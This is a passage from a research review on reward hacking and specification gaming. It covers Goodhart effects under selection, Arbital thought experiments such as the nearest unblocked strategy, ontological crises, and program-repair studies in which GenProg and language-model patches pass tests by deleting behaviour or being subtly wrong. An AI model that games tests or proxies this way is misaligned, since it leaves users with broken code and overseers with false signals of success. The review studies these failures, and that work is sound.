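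Three options are enough to show why the two cases differ. Suppose their true rewards are 0, 1 and 3 and their proxy rewards are 0, 2 and 3. Both rewards rank the options in the same order, so the proxy is safe if the system must pick a single option. If the system can also choose at random, it can toss a fair coin between the worst and best options, which has an expected reward of 1.5 on both scales. The middle option has a higher proxy reward than the coin toss (2 against 1.5) but a lower true reward (1 against 1.5). The ability to randomise therefore makes the proxy hackable without adding any new outcome. However, the best option is still best on both scales, so a system that fully maximised the proxy would do no harm.

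The guarantee for finite sets is only that some safe proxy exists for a given set, so a designer could in principle look at the set and then choose the proxy. That proxy may no longer be safe after the set changes, whether the system expands the set itself or engineers install new actions. Skalse and colleagues also warn that hackability is "far from a guarantee of hacking". Their theorems show that larger sets of policies create more opportunities for failure, but not how often those failures occur.

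*Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (2026) makes the stronger claim that as an agent gains tools, the share of relevant qualities that evaluation covers falls towards zero. It assumes that the number of ways for work to be good or bad grows with the combinations of tools the agent can use, while evaluation effort grows at most in proportion to the number of tools. Ten tools form 45 pairs and a thousand form 499,500. If evaluators can run ten checks per tool, they can check every pair in the small system but only 2 percent of the pairs in the large one. The first assumption may not hold, because many combinations could be harmless or fail in ways that a general test would catch. The argument also applies when engineers supply the tools, though an agent that writes its own might outpace its evaluators sooner.

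### Choosing the best of many options

A proxy can also mislead because the system picks whichever option scores highest. Write an option's score as

U = V + X,

where V is its true value and X is the error in the score. Even if the errors average zero over all options, the winner's error will tend to be positive, because a lucky error helps an option to win.

The effect is easiest to see when all the options are equally good, so the winner depends only on the errors. The table gives the winner's expected error for two error distributions, each with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The first is normal, and the second is a shifted and rescaled Pareto distribution in which the chance of an error larger than x is roughly proportional to 1/x³ for large x.

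| Number of options | Winner's error, normal | Winner's error, Pareto |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.5 | 1.7 |
| 100 | 2.5 | 5.5 |
| 1,000 | 3.2 | 13.9 |
| 1,000,000 | 4.9 | 155 |

With ten options the distributions are hard to tell apart, so a designer who tried only a few would have little warning of what a longer search might find.

Now suppose the options' true values also vary, following a normal distribution with standard deviation 1, independently of the errors. If the errors follow the same distribution, true value and error contribute equally, on average, to the winner's score. The winner of a thousand options has an expected true value of 2.3, and the winner of a million has 3.4, so the designer still gains from a longer search even though the error grows. With the Pareto errors, the winner of a thousand has an expected true value of only about 0.3, and the winner of a million about 0.03.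 Lengthening the search at first improves on a random pick, but then loses nearly all of that improvement.

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove general versions of this contrast. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the chance of an extreme value falls more slowly than any exponential function. Suppose we accept only options whose score exceeds a threshold, and then raise the threshold without limit. If error and true value are independent and the error has a sufficiently heavier tail, the expected true value of the accepted options returns to the average of all options, because an enormous score most likely comes from one enormous error. If the error's tail instead falls faster than any exponential and true value has no upper limit, the expected true value grows without limit, because enormous errors are so rare that a high score usually requires a good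 option as well.

The same division affects a common safeguard in training language models, which penalises a model for moving away from its original behaviour, as measured by KL divergence. If the original model's rewards are heavy-tailed, a new policy can raise the chance of a reward above t to c/t, for some constant c. This adds about c to the average reward, but the KL divergence shrinks to zero as t increases. The penalty therefore cannot rule out policies with a very high reward and no gain in true value.

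Kwa and colleagues then examined real reward models, the networks that score a language model's answers. One such model, Starling 7B-alpha, scored 16,000 texts by a Llama chat model, and the scores looked roughly normal, which suggests light-tailed errors. Yet earlier experiments had found that training too hard against reward models makes the results worse. Kwa and colleagues think this happens because error and value are not independent.

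Kwa and colleagues give an example of the harm done when error depends on true value. True value follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Options with a true value between −1 and 1 have normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 2, and all others have no error. Very high scores then come almost entirely from the middle group, so the expected true value tends to 1 as the selection threshold rises. Kwa and colleagues give the limit as 0, but a high threshold favours options near the top of that group, so the limit is 1. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) constructs a worse case, in which maximising the proxy drives the true goal to its minimum. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) calls such cases strong Goodhart, as opposed to weak Goodhart, where further optimisation is merely useless.

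In all these calculations, n is the number of options the system compares. It can grow because the space is larger or because the system makes more attempts in the same space. Selection among noisy scores is therefore a reason to treat both the size of the space and optimisation pressure as predictors of failure, and it occurs without any change to the system's rules or concepts.

### Whether new options carry larger errors

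A transformed space might still be more dangerous than a merely larger one if its new options have a different error distribution. Among a thousand equally good options whose errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, the highest-scoring option has an expected error of 3.2. Adding a thousand more of the same kind raises that only to 3.4. But if the new options' errors have a standard deviation of 2, the expected error is about 6.5. It would take more than ten billion options of the old kind to reach that figure.

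Unfamiliar options plausibly have larger errors because designers test a score on the solutions they know and correct the faults they find, which leaves only small errors on those solutions. Nobody has made such corrections for solutions outside the designer's space. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) gives another reason to expect large errors. An algorithm that changes its own environment, such as a recommendation system that alters its users' habits, can set up feedback loops, which might produce heavy-tailed gaps between its performance in testing and in use.

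In both cases, the larger errors come from the options and not from transformation itself, so a system that had those options from the start would face the same errors. Demke and Ventura's two equivalent programs are an example. Transformation can still matter when the search budget is limited, but it could also lead to a region with smaller errors than the old one, for instance if the system's new concepts match the designer's purpose better than its original ones.

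Preventing reward hacking requires distinguishing loopholes from welcome surprises like AlphaGo's Move 37. In the notation above, both have a high U, but they differ in X, which the designer cannot observe directly. AlphaGo's designers wanted it to win, and the rules of Go determine who wins, so the error in the final result is zero for a game played on the board. Even a vast search over legal games therefore cannot find a winning option that defeats the designers' purpose. A filter that rejected every unfamiliar option would have excluded Move 37 without preventing any loopholes.

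### Yudkowsky's arguments about wide searches

In articles on Arbital, Eliezer Yudkowsky and others give four connected arguments that powerful systems will find bad solutions their designers overlooked. The arguments are informal and concern systems more capable than any that existed when the articles appeared.

The unforeseen maximum, an overlooked option that scores higher than the intended one, is the simplest of the four. It requires only that the system's space differ from the designer's. Arbital suggests confining a system to approved kinds of policy, instead of letting it search everything except a list of prohibited ones. This gives little protection if the system can change its own space and redefine which policies count as approved.

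Yudkowsky, in *Edge instantiation*, argues that the highest-scoring solution will usually be extreme as well as unforeseen. He credits the AI researcher Stuart Russell with the observation that maximising some features of a solution tends to push the unconstrained features to extremes. His example is an early proposal to have AI systems make people smile. If a system can turn a mass M of material into smiling faces of mass s each, it gets M/s faces, so it maximises the number by making s as small as possible. A tonne of matter makes about 14 people of 70 kilograms each, or a million faces of one gram. Each time the system learns to make a smaller face, the best-scoring solution moves further from a happy person.

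Limiting the goal does not necessarily solve this problem. Yudkowsky imagines telling an agent to put at least four buckets of water in a cauldron, with no credit for more. The agent might still flood the workplace to raise its chance of success from 99.9 to 99.99 percent. This happens within a fixed space of options, because optimisation pressure pushes a system to the extremes of whatever space it has. New options change where those extremes are.

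Arbital's *Nearest unblocked strategy* gives the expansion of options a larger role. In its hypothetical example, programmers build an AI to increase human happiness, and at first it tells jokes and takes out people's rubbish. As it becomes more capable, it thinks of giving people heroin. The programmers add a penalty for that, and the AI behaves well until its options expand again and it thinks of cocaine. They ban a list of drugs, and it plans research into a drug that is not on the list. Each new plan closely resembles the last one but is not covered by the existing penalty.

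In a fixed, finite space this process has to end, though it may take a long time, because every successful patch removes at least one of a finite number of bad options. If the space keeps growing, patching may never remove all the bad options. The argument depends on repeated expansion from any source, and in the imagined history some of it comes from programmers who add computing power.

Arbital lists three preconditions for this kind of failure. The system must search for whatever leads to its goal, so that blocking one route leads it to similar ones. The domain must be too complicated for the designers to describe every neighbouring option. And the system must lack a complete definition of what is valuable in that domain. Chess programs avoid the problem because the rules define checkmate exactly. In the comments on the article, a reader, Paul, objects that designers are unlikely to build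 a system that maximises a simple quantity minus a list of exceptions, since that approach looks hopeless for many reasons. The author replies that they may disagree about whether advanced AI systems will maximise anything over a complicated space.

*Cognitive uncontainability* (Yudkowsky, 2015) generalises the point about complicated domains. It calls an agent cognitively uncontainable when people cannot hold all its possible strategies in their minds. Noughts and crosses is simple enough that even a perfect player cannot surprise us. *Rich domain* defines the term as a domain whose possibilities are too many and too irregular for us to find all the best strategies, and whose known rules don't let us rule out unwanted events with confidence.

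Whether a game is rich depends on where its boundaries lie. Arbital's *Almost all real-world domains are rich* points out that a player in a physical game of chess could also distract the opponent, bribe the referee or switch pieces while nobody is looking. The same applies to Go. Move 37 was safe because the designers wanted a win on the board, but a system that could act outside the board could obtain a recorded win they did not want.

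Yudkowsky notes that a system can be less competent overall than its designers and still surprise them by searching a part of the space that people find hard to think about. He believes that most anecdotes about surprising algorithms fit this description. He reserves the term "strong uncontainability" for agents that know facts we lack. Someone from the eleventh century who saw a drawing of an air conditioner would not recognise it as a way to cool a house. Similarly, a designer who lacked the relevant concepts could not check a specification against the solution even after seeing it. But the system could have had those concepts all along, so this argument does not need transformation either.

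### Goals stated in concepts that the system discards

A change of concepts can break a specification even when it adds no options. In *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, de Blanc (2011) considers an agent whose goal refers to things in its own model of the world, or ontology. For example, programmers might give the agent the goal of keeping a region at a certain temperature, and define temperature by the movement of atoms. If the agent then adopts a quantum model in which atoms are not basic or clearly defined objects, the goal may no longer refer to anything, which de Blanc calls an ontological crisis.

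In his notation, the goal is a function U that assigns a value to each state of the old ontology, O₀, but not to the states of the new one, O₁. He therefore looks for a map φ from O₁ to O₀, so that the agent can value a new state s by U(φ(s)). The map can be probabilistic, sending one new state to several old ones with different weights. He chooses φ and a second map, from O₀ to O₁, so that the two models' predictions about movements and observations match as closely as possible.

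De Blanc tried this on an agent that believes it is in a corridor with four locations and then discovers that there are five. The agent can move left or right, and it can see only whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. His program matched the ends of the new corridor to the ends of the old one, the new second location to the old second, and the new fourth to the old third. The new middle location had no counterpart, so the program split it between the old second and third with weights of 0.503 and 0.496. The translation preserved the agent's goal of standing at the right end.

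The same map would have preserved a different goal less well. Suppose the designer had wanted the agent to stand in the second location from the left. The map gives the new second location a value of 1 and the middle location a value of 0.503, so the agent gets about half credit for standing somewhere the designer never rated. If reaching the second location lost more value than the remaining credit would add, the agent would stop in the middle. De Blanc describes his method as ad hoc and too slow for large ontologies, and presents it as a starting point.

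Arbital's *Ontology identification problem* uses the example of an AI whose goal is to make as much diamond as possible. Diamond seems easy to define as carbon atoms that each bond to four others. An AI might represent a carbon atom as a basic object of type 6, and its programmers could write a goal that counts such objects. If the AI then learns nuclear physics and represents carbon as a nucleus with six protons, the count may find nothing. Someone also has to decide whether carbon-14, which has two extra neutrons, still qualifies. Designers may not know what diamond is ultimately made of, or they may know but be unable to find it in the agent's model. The article predicts that the second problem will come first, because a system is likely to find a more efficient way to represent diamonds long before it discovers new physics.

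This is the most direct argument that transformation has an effect of its own. Even when the available physical actions, the agent's effort and the designer's wishes all stay the same, a change in the agent's concepts may change how it ranks those actions. Neither the number of options nor optimisation pressure can explain that change in ranking.

However, the argument applies only when the goal is written in the system's own vocabulary. The game computed the score in CoastRunners, and the Lego arm's reward was based on the height of a block face, so either agent could have reorganised its concepts completely without changing what earned reward. De Blanc considers defining goals by an agent's sensory input, which a new ontology leaves unchanged, but rejects the idea because such a signal is only a proxy for the changes that designers care about. Designers who avoid ontological crises this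 way still face the ordinary risk that the agent will game the signal.

An ontological crisis also need not produce specification gaming. An agent whose goal refers to nothing has no high score to pursue, and its behaviour may be erratic or useless. Gaming requires a translated goal that is still well defined but distorted, like the one that gives half credit for the middle of the corridor. The evidence that this happens is limited to thought experiments and one toy problem, in which the translation preserved the original goal.

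A related theorem covers systems that keep their states, actions and rewards but replace their predictions of what each action will do. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* considers two such predictive models and a set of policies that contains an open set. The models must rank some two policies in opposite orders, unless one model makes all policies equally good or both rank them identically. A planner that replaces its model will therefore usually reverse some of its preferences, even though the reward is unchanged and no policy is new. For finite sets of policies, a safe alternative is generally guaranteed for reward hacking but not for this problem.

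The reversals can be small. Let δ be the largest difference between the probabilities that the two models assign to any event following the same action in the same state, and let rewards lie between 0 and 1. For an agent that looks about ten steps ahead, one policy cannot beat another by more than about 100δ under one model and lose to it by more than about 100δ under the other. For an agent that looks a hundred steps ahead, the limit is about 10,000δ. If δ is 0.001, the limit is 0.1 out of a possible total reward of 10 for the first agent, and 10 out of a possible 100 for the second. Whether a reversal does harm depends on which model is more accurate. A planner that switches to a more accurate model may drop a policy that looked good only because the old model's predictions were wrong.

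## Program synthesis and repair experiments with richer languages

In program synthesis, the automatic writing of programs, experimenters can count how often giving a working system more options causes it to go wrong. The system searches the programs that its language can express, so adding an operator to the language enlarges the search space.

### Synthesis from a grammar and a specification

*Automatic Programming* (Lyu, Ray and colleagues, 2024) describes two approaches that predate language models. Deductive synthesis derives a program from a detailed formal description. Inductive synthesis looks for a program that fits a few input-output pairs, as the FlashFill tool does for spreadsheets. Syntax-guided synthesis also starts from a formal description, but the user adds a grammar, a set of rules for building the expressions the program may contain. Let φ(f, x) be the condition that a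 function f must meet on input x, and let E be the set of expressions the grammar permits. The task is to find an expression e in E for which φ(e, x) holds for every x.

Many tools solve such problems with a loop between a learner and a checker. The learner starts with no examples, and in each round it proposes an expression that fits all the examples collected so far. The checker either proves that the expression meets the specification on every input or returns a counterexample, which is an input where the expression fails, together with a correct output. The tool adds the counterexample to the examples, and the learner tries again.

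Suppose the specification requires the larger of two numbers, a and b. The learner proposes a, and the checker returns a counterexample: for a = 1 and b = 2, the answer should be 2. The learner then proposes b, and the checker returns a = 3 and b = 1, where the answer should be 3. The correct program, "if a > b then a, else b", fits both examples. So does a × b, since 1 × 2 = 2 and 3 × 1 = 3, but the learner can propose it only if the grammar includes multiplication. If it does propose a × b, it needs another counterexample, such as a = b = 2, before it can find the correct program.

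### Five tools and six grammars

In *Overfitting in Synthesis*, Padhi, Millstein and colleagues (2019) measured how much this matters in practice. They ran five leading tools on 180 problems with each of six grammars, allowing 30 minutes per run. Each problem was to find a loop invariant, a statement about a program's variables that is true before the loop starts and after every pass. Programmers use invariants to prove that a loop ends in the right state.

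As the grammar grew, each tool at first failed on fewer problems, because it could express solutions that smaller grammars could not. Failures then rose. With multiplication by constants added to the grammar, the tool CVC4 failed on 21 problems that it could solve with a less expressive grammar. It had solved 18 of them with a grammar that offered only comparisons.

Padhi and colleagues then recorded every candidate that one of the tools, LoopInvGen, proposed. They compared pairs of successful runs on the same problem with different grammars. The richer grammar made the tool slower in 65 percent of pairs. In 67 percent of these slower cases, the number of rounds stayed the same, so the extra time went into searching a larger space. In 27 percent, the tool needed more rounds because it proposed more expressions that fitted the examples but broke the specification, which is the sign of overfitting.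 In the other 6 percent, it needed fewer rounds. The richer grammar therefore led to both a slower run and more rounds in about 18 percent of all pairs. These figures leave out runs that never finished, since the number of rounds they would have needed is unknown.

One of the problems, fib_19, uses a short program that starts with whole numbers m and n, where 0 ≤ m ≤ n, and sets x to 0 and y to m. While x is less than n, the program adds 1 to x, and if x is then greater than m, it also adds 1 to y. The invariant must be strong enough to prove that y equals n at the end. With m = 2 and n = 4, x takes the values 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 while y takes the values 2, 2, 2, 3, 4. LoopInvGen's results were as follows.

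| Grammar | What it adds to the one above | Rounds | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equalities | =, with "and", "or" and "not" | no solution | – |
| Intervals | <, ≤, >, ≥ | 19 | 0.32 |
| Octagons | addition and subtraction | 57 | 2.49 |
| Polyhedra | multiplication by a constant | 57 | 2.48 |
| Polynomials | multiplication of variables | 76 | 55.3 |
| Peano | arbitrary integer arithmetic | 88 | 68.0 |

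With both Polyhedra and Peano, the tool arrived at the same invariant:

(n ≥ y) and (y ≥ x) and ((m = y) or (x ≥ m and x ≥ y)).

When the loop ends, x is at least n, so the first two conditions give n ≥ y ≥ x ≥ n, which means y = n. The invariant uses only comparisons, so the Intervals grammar can already express it. Peano's extra arithmetic contributed nothing to the answer and added 31 rounds compared with Polyhedra. LoopInvGen assembles an invariant from smaller pieces, and one piece it tried with Peano included the equations 2y = n and y(m − 1) = m. Equations like these can hold by coincidence in the learner's few example states, but they have nothing to do with how the loop works.

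### The potential for overfitting

Padhi and colleagues define the potential for overfitting, Ω. For a problem S and a set Z of correct examples,

Ω(S, Z) = the number of expressions in E that agree with every example in Z but do not satisfy S.

In the example of the larger number, a × b contributes one to Ω until a counterexample rules it out.

Their Theorem 5 is the simplest of the five and bears most directly on richer languages. If E₁ ⊆ E₂, then for the same specification and examples,

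Ω with E₁ ≤ Ω with E₂.

Expanding a grammar keeps every wrong expression that already fit the examples. Similarly, a hackable proxy remains hackable when more policies are added to the set being considered.

The other theorems concern the number of examples. Let X be a finite set of inputs, Y a finite set of outputs and m a whole number smaller than |X|, the number of inputs. Theorem 1 applies when the grammar can express more different functions than the sum

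Σ |X|! · |Y|ⁱ / (|X| − i)!, for i from 0 to m.

For every learner, there is then a solvable problem that it cannot solve with m counterexamples. The sum counts the possible sequences of up to m examples. A deterministic learner makes only one proposal after each sequence, so if there are more functions than sequences, it never proposes some of the functions. With three inputs, two outputs and m = 1, the sum is 1 + 3 × 2 = 7, but there are 2³ = 8 functions. If the grammar can express all eight, every learner will miss at least one of them after a single counterexample. Another learner could guess that function immediately, but it would miss a different one.

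Theorem 3 has a similar condition. If the grammar can express more functions than

|X|! · |Y|ᵐ / (m! · (|X| − m)!),

then some solvable problem has Ω(S, Z) > 0 for every set Z of m examples. The formula counts the possible sets of m examples. In the small case above it gives 6, which is again less than 8, so for some function any single example leaves a wrong candidate standing.

Theorems 2 and 4 extend these two results to countably infinite sets of inputs, but only for grammars that express uncountably many functions. Ordinary programming languages don't meet that condition, because a program is a finite string of symbols, and a countable set of symbols yields only countably many finite strings. Therefore, the finite theorems matter for real machines, whose numbers have a limited size.

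A higher Ω also does not guarantee a higher failure rate. Suppose a small grammar contains four wrong expressions and one right one that fit the examples, while a larger grammar contains ten wrong and ten right. Ω rises from 4 to 10, but a learner that picks among them at random would be wrong 50 percent of the time instead of 80 percent. A learner that doesn't pick at random could do better or worse than either figure, depending on which candidates it tries first.

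#### Searching simple languages first

Padhi and colleagues' remedies change that order. PLearn runs several copies of a tool in parallel, each with a different grammar up to the richest one allowed, and returns the first solution any of them finds. With PLearn, the five tools tended to fail on fewer problems as the richest grammar grew.

Running six copies takes a lot of computation, so Padhi and colleagues also devised hybrid enumeration, which interleaves the grammars in a single run. A grammar with c building blocks (variables, constants and operators) has very roughly cᵏ expressions of size k, and the method works through combinations of grammar and size in increasing order of that number. With 5 blocks in a small grammar and 10 in a larger one, it would try the small grammar's expressions of size 4 (5⁴ = 625) before the larger grammar's expressions of size 3 (10³ = 1,000). The version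 of LoopInvGen that won its track of a 2018 competition solved 115 of the track's problems in 2,191 seconds. With hybrid enumeration, the tool solved 117 in 429 seconds, including two that no entrant had solved.

This is some evidence against the hypothesis that changing a problem space makes failures more likely. A tool with hybrid enumeration can eventually reach everything that the richest grammar expresses, yet it failed less often than the same tool searching that grammar as one undivided space. A system that moved to a richer language only after a simpler one failed would search in much the same order, so it might propose fewer spurious programs than a fixed system that had the whole language from the start.

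### From delay to failure

The checker in these experiments is complete, meaning that it considers every input, so it rejects any spurious invariant that LoopInvGen proposes. Such candidates can only slow the search. Padhi and colleagues count a failure when the tool finds no answer within 30 minutes, not when it returns a wrong one. A specification failure could occur only if somebody had written the wrong formula.

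If we remove the checker and keep only the first two examples, a × b becomes an acceptable answer to the request for the larger number. Ω then counts the unwanted programs that a user might receive. Padhi and colleagues say that their notion of overfitting does not apply when the examples are the whole specification, because every program that fits them is valid by definition. But the user wanted the larger number, so a valid program that does something else is a specification failure. Padhi and colleagues also mention work by Inala and Singh on synthesis from examples alone, in which widening the grammar step by step greatly reduced the number of examples needed to find programs that worked on new data.

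A software test suite is also a set of examples, because it checks a program on only some of the inputs it must handle. Program repair is a case where a system searches for programs that pass such tests.

### GenProg's patches

A generate-and-validate repair system starts with a faulty program and a test suite in which at least one test exposes the fault. It generates altered versions of the program until one passes all the tests. A patch that does so is called plausible, whether or not it is correct. GenProg, one of the best-known early systems, generates these versions with a genetic algorithm, and its developers reported that it had fixed 55 of 105 defects in large C programs.

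In *An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-and-Validate Patch Generation Systems*, Qi, Long and colleagues (2015) examined all 414 patches behind that result. When they compared the patched programs' outputs with the correct outputs, only 110 patches were plausible. Five were correct, covering two defects.

The other 304 patches passed because of faults in the testing setup. For libtiff, a library for image files, 73 of the 78 test scripts checked only that the program finished with an exit code of 0, not that it produced the right image. The test script for the php interpreter was itself written in php and ran on the patched interpreter, so a patch could pass by making the interpreter crash in a way that the setup counted as success. In practice the tests depended on the exit code, which made the specification looser than anyone had realised.

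Qi and colleagues found that 104 of the 110 plausible patches amounted to deleting part of the program's behaviour. Typically, only one test exercised the faulty feature and no test required it to work, so a patch could pass the suite by removing it. In libtiff, a check against integer overflow was firing when it shouldn't. GenProg's patches removed the check, which reopened a security hole that let attackers run code remotely.

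Qi and colleagues built Kali to find out how much GenProg's more elaborate search contributed. Kali can do little except delete code. It forces a branch to go one way, inserts an early return or removes a statement. Kali found plausible patches for 27 defects and correct ones for three, compared with 18 and two for GenProg. For both systems, about 89 percent of the defects with a plausible patch had no correct one. Kali's search differed in other ways, such as covering more source files, so this was not a controlled comparison of languages. Still, a system with a very limited language can have specification failures as often as one with a richer language.

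Tighter tests did stop the failures. Qi and colleagues repaired the testing setup, added tests that exposed the bad patches and ran GenProg again on the same defects. It found 13 new patches, all wrong. After they added two more tests, it found none. One likely reason is that GenProg's search space contained hardly any correct patches. The search space of a later system, SPR, contained correct patches for about 20 of the 105 defects, and only three of those patches were also in GenProg's space. This fits the prediction from Wiggins's framework that failures should cluster where the search space lacks the intended solution.

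### SPR and Prophet in sixteen search spaces

Long and Rinard (2016) ran the repair experiment closest to Padhi and colleagues' in *An Analysis of the Search Spaces*. They studied SPR and its successor Prophet, which search the same patches in different orders. SPR orders them by hand-written rules, while Prophet uses a statistical model of patches that human developers wrote for earlier defects.

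Long and Rinard varied the search space in three ways. They changed the number of program statements the systems could alter, from 100 to 2,000, with 200 as the baseline. They added "less than", "greater than" and comparisons between two variables to the language for conditions, which at first could only test whether a value equalled a constant. They also let patches replace a variable with a small formula. These choices gave 16 search spaces, which they applied to 69 defects from the GenProg collection, excluding 36 entries that were deliberate changes rather than defects.

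Correct patches were very rare. For 45 of the 69 defects, none of the search spaces contained one, and for 15 of the other 24, none contained more than one. Plausible patches were typically hundreds to a thousand times as common as correct ones, except in php, where they were tens of times as common. Long and Rinard attribute the difference to php's test suite, which had 8,471 tests, while no other program had more than 773.

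Both systems ran for up to 12 hours on each of the 24 defects for which at least one search space contained a correct patch. The table combines the results for php and the other programs, which were reported separately, and its last column gives wrong patches as a share of all first accepted patches.

| System and space | Defects with a correct patch in the space | First accepted patch correct | First accepted patch wrong | No patch in 12 hours | Share wrong |
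|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prophet, baseline | 19 | 15 | 7 | 2 | 32% |
| Prophet, richer conditions | 19 | 11 | 11 | 2 | 50% |
| Prophet, richer replacements | 20 | 15 | 7 | 2 | 32% |
| Prophet, 2,000 statements | 20 | 11 | 7 | 6 | 39% |
| Prophet, all three changes | 24 | 6 | 11 | 7 | 65% |
| SPR, baseline | 19 | 11 | 10 | 3 | 48% |
| SPR, richer conditions | 19 | 11 | 10 | 3 | 48% |
| SPR, all three changes | 24 | 7 | 9 | 8 | 56% |

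The largest space contained correct patches for five more defects than the baseline, but Prophet found a correct patch first for nine fewer. Long and Rinard give two reasons. A larger space takes longer to test, so the system more often runs out of time. It also contains more plausible but wrong patches, and one of these may come up before the correct patch and block it. Wrong patches blocked correct ones for four defects in the baseline space and eleven in the largest.

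The row for Prophet with richer conditions is the best test of expressiveness because little else changed. The same 19 defects had correct patches in the search space, and Prophet could alter the same statements and timed out equally often. Excluding php, the number of plausible patches Prophet found rose from 2,564 to 10,968, while the number of correct ones fell from seven to six. The share of wrong answers rose from 32 to 50 percent.

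Yet the same enrichment did not change SPR's totals, although SPR's plausible patches also quadrupled outside php. Richer replacements did not change Prophet's totals. A more expressive language adds more wrong programs to the search space, but whether the system returns one depends on the order in which it tries them. The shares also describe only the 24 defects for which at least one of the spaces contained a correct patch. Any patch that the systems accepted for the other 45 would have been wrong.

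### Patches by language models

Language models now write patches in full programming languages, which are far more expressive than the search spaces of SPR or Prophet. Many studies of these patches use SWE-bench, a collection of real issues from 12 Python projects, or SWE-bench Verified, a subset of 500 issues that developers screened for OpenAI. The model receives the issue and the code, and the benchmark runs hidden tests on its patch.

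*What's in a Benchmark?* (2026) reports that an early analysis by Aleithan and others looked at 251 patches that GPT-4 wrote using a program called SWE-agent, and found that 12.75 percent were wrong but passed.

In *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025) studied 877 passing patches from three later tools. SWE-bench runs only the test files that the developers changed when they fixed the issue. When Wang and colleagues ran all the developers' tests, 7.8 percent of the patches failed. They then had a language model write new tests to distinguish each patch from the developers' own, and found a difference in behaviour for 29.6 percent. A difference is not always an error. Of 77 such patches that they inspected by hand, 22 were wrong, four were right and 51 remained uncertain.

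One of the wrong patches resembles GenProg's. The mathematics library SymPy gave an error about imaginary coordinates when a user created a point with real ones while automatic evaluation was off. The patch skipped the check whenever evaluation was off, which removed the false error but also let imaginary coordinates through. But most of the 77 patches were not deletions. In 21 of them, the difference came from an extra change that the developers had not made, and in only four from a missing change.

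The problem persists with more capable models. In *SWE-Proof* (2026), Ma, Mikek and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4.8, which passed the tests on 85.0 percent of the 500 issues. Language models acting as auditors then searched for inputs on which each passing patch behaved differently from the developers' patch. The audit rejected about 32 percent of the passing patches, lowering the pass rate to 58.2 percent of the issues. Some of the rejected patches may have been acceptable alternatives, as Wang and colleagues' uncertain cases suggest.

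Stronger tests lead to a similar conclusion. The *SWE-ABS* (2026) project added tests to SWE-bench Verified. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (Wu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reports that the new tests rejected 2,184 of 11,041 patches that had previously passed, or about 20 percent. In a sample of 100 rejected patches, *SWE-ABS* attributes 47 to logic errors and 35 to incomplete fixes. But for 53 of the 500 tasks, some of the added tests depended on peculiarities of the developers' patch, and the team had to revise or remove them.

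*Longtail-SWE* (2026), a benchmark of less common programming languages, has examples of both kinds of fault with the more recent Claude Opus 5.5. The tests for one task covered only five of the error types they should have covered and accepted a wrong patch. The tests for another rejected three patches that did what the issue asked.

These percentages do not form a trend, because each study looked for errors differently, but they show that plausible but wrong patches are still common. The ratio of wrong patches to correct ones has changed since SPR and Prophet. Wu and colleagues caution that Long and Rinard's ratios are specific to those systems, and most language-model patches that pass appear to be correct, even though the models could write any program. If expressiveness alone determined failure, they should do far worse than Prophet. A model's training probably makes it try sensible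 programs first, as Prophet's statistical model did on a much smaller scale.

#### Repeated attempts and complete checkers

Hidden tests also remove some of the selection pressure present in GenProg, which generated variants until one passed the tests and so selected directly for whatever passed. A model that never sees the tests cannot do that, and its wrong patches may just be ordinary mistakes that the tests missed.

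Wu and colleagues describe an experiment that restores some of the optimisation pressure. Two older models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o, worked on 449 tasks with visible tests generated by another program. Among the first patches that passed those tests, 50 of 229 from Claude (22 percent) and 58 of 176 from GPT-4o (33 percent) failed the hidden evaluation. After the models revised their patches in response to the visible tests, the counts rose to 64 of 251 (25 percent) and 71 of 198 (36 percent). Each model had 22 more patches that passed the visible tests, but the number of those that failed the hidden evaluation grew by 14 for Claude and 13 for GPT-4o. The models used the same language throughout, so this small rise is evidence that optimisation pressure predicts these failures.

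Ma and colleagues' study replaced the tests with a complete checker. They wrote a formal specification for each issue and gave it to Claude Opus 4.8 along with a program that checks proofs. The model passed the hidden tests on 94 to 96 percent of issues, depending on the proof system. Under a stricter standard, which also required a verified implementation that matched the patch, the average fell by only 0.9 points. When the specification was in structured English, with no proof checker, 97.8 percent passed the tests but only 80.0 percent passed the audit. As in Padhi and colleagues' experiments, few programs that merely fit the examples got past a complete checker.

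The benefit disappeared when the model had to write the formal specification itself. Its patches then passed the hidden tests on 84 to 86 percent of issues, about the same as with no specification. In a separate experiment, only 56 percent of the model's specifications survived an audit, most often because they left some of the required behaviour unconstrained. A valid proof against such a specification doesn't cover the missing behaviour, so the gap between specification and purpose is now in the formula instead of the tests.

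### Languages that the experimenter enlarged

Padhi and colleagues chose the grammars for their tools, and Long and Rinard chose the extensions for SPR and Prophet. Their results are therefore evidence about expressiveness, and only indirectly about systems that enlarge their own languages. Such systems exist, but these experiments did not include any. The language models had a full programming language from the start and were not also tested with a smaller one.

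To test the hypothesis, Long and Rinard's design would also need a version of Prophet that starts with the baseline conditions and can add "less than" and "greater than" itself. The results would depend heavily on when it added them. In the baseline space, Prophet found a plausible patch for 22 of the 24 defects, and seven of its first patches were wrong. A system that enlarged its language only after finding no patch that passed the tests would have done so for just two defects, and would have returned the same seven wrong patches without changing its space.

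## Reports on programs that rewrite their own search

Padhi and colleagues enlarged their tools' languages by hand, as did Long and Rinard. A few programs have changed their own concepts, rules or code, and their developers have described what happened. These reports rarely compare the program with an otherwise similar one that couldn't change itself, but they usually give enough detail to work out what the program could change, what stayed fixed, and whether an ordinary search with the same options would have found the same loophole.

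### AM

Douglas Lenat wrote AM, short for Automated Mathematician, as his doctoral project at Stanford in the 1970s. *Eurisko, the Computer with a Mind of its Own* (Johnson, 1984) explains that the program began with 115 concepts from set theory and several hundred heuristics, which are rules of thumb for finding promising ideas. One heuristic was to generalize any concept that had few examples. By modifying and combining concepts, AM arrived at natural numbers, multiplication and primes.

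AM could add concepts to its vocabulary, but its heuristics were fixed. After about 200 discoveries, the share of new concepts that were any good fell from 62.5 percent to less than 10 percent, and the program began to define concepts such as numbers that are both odd and even.

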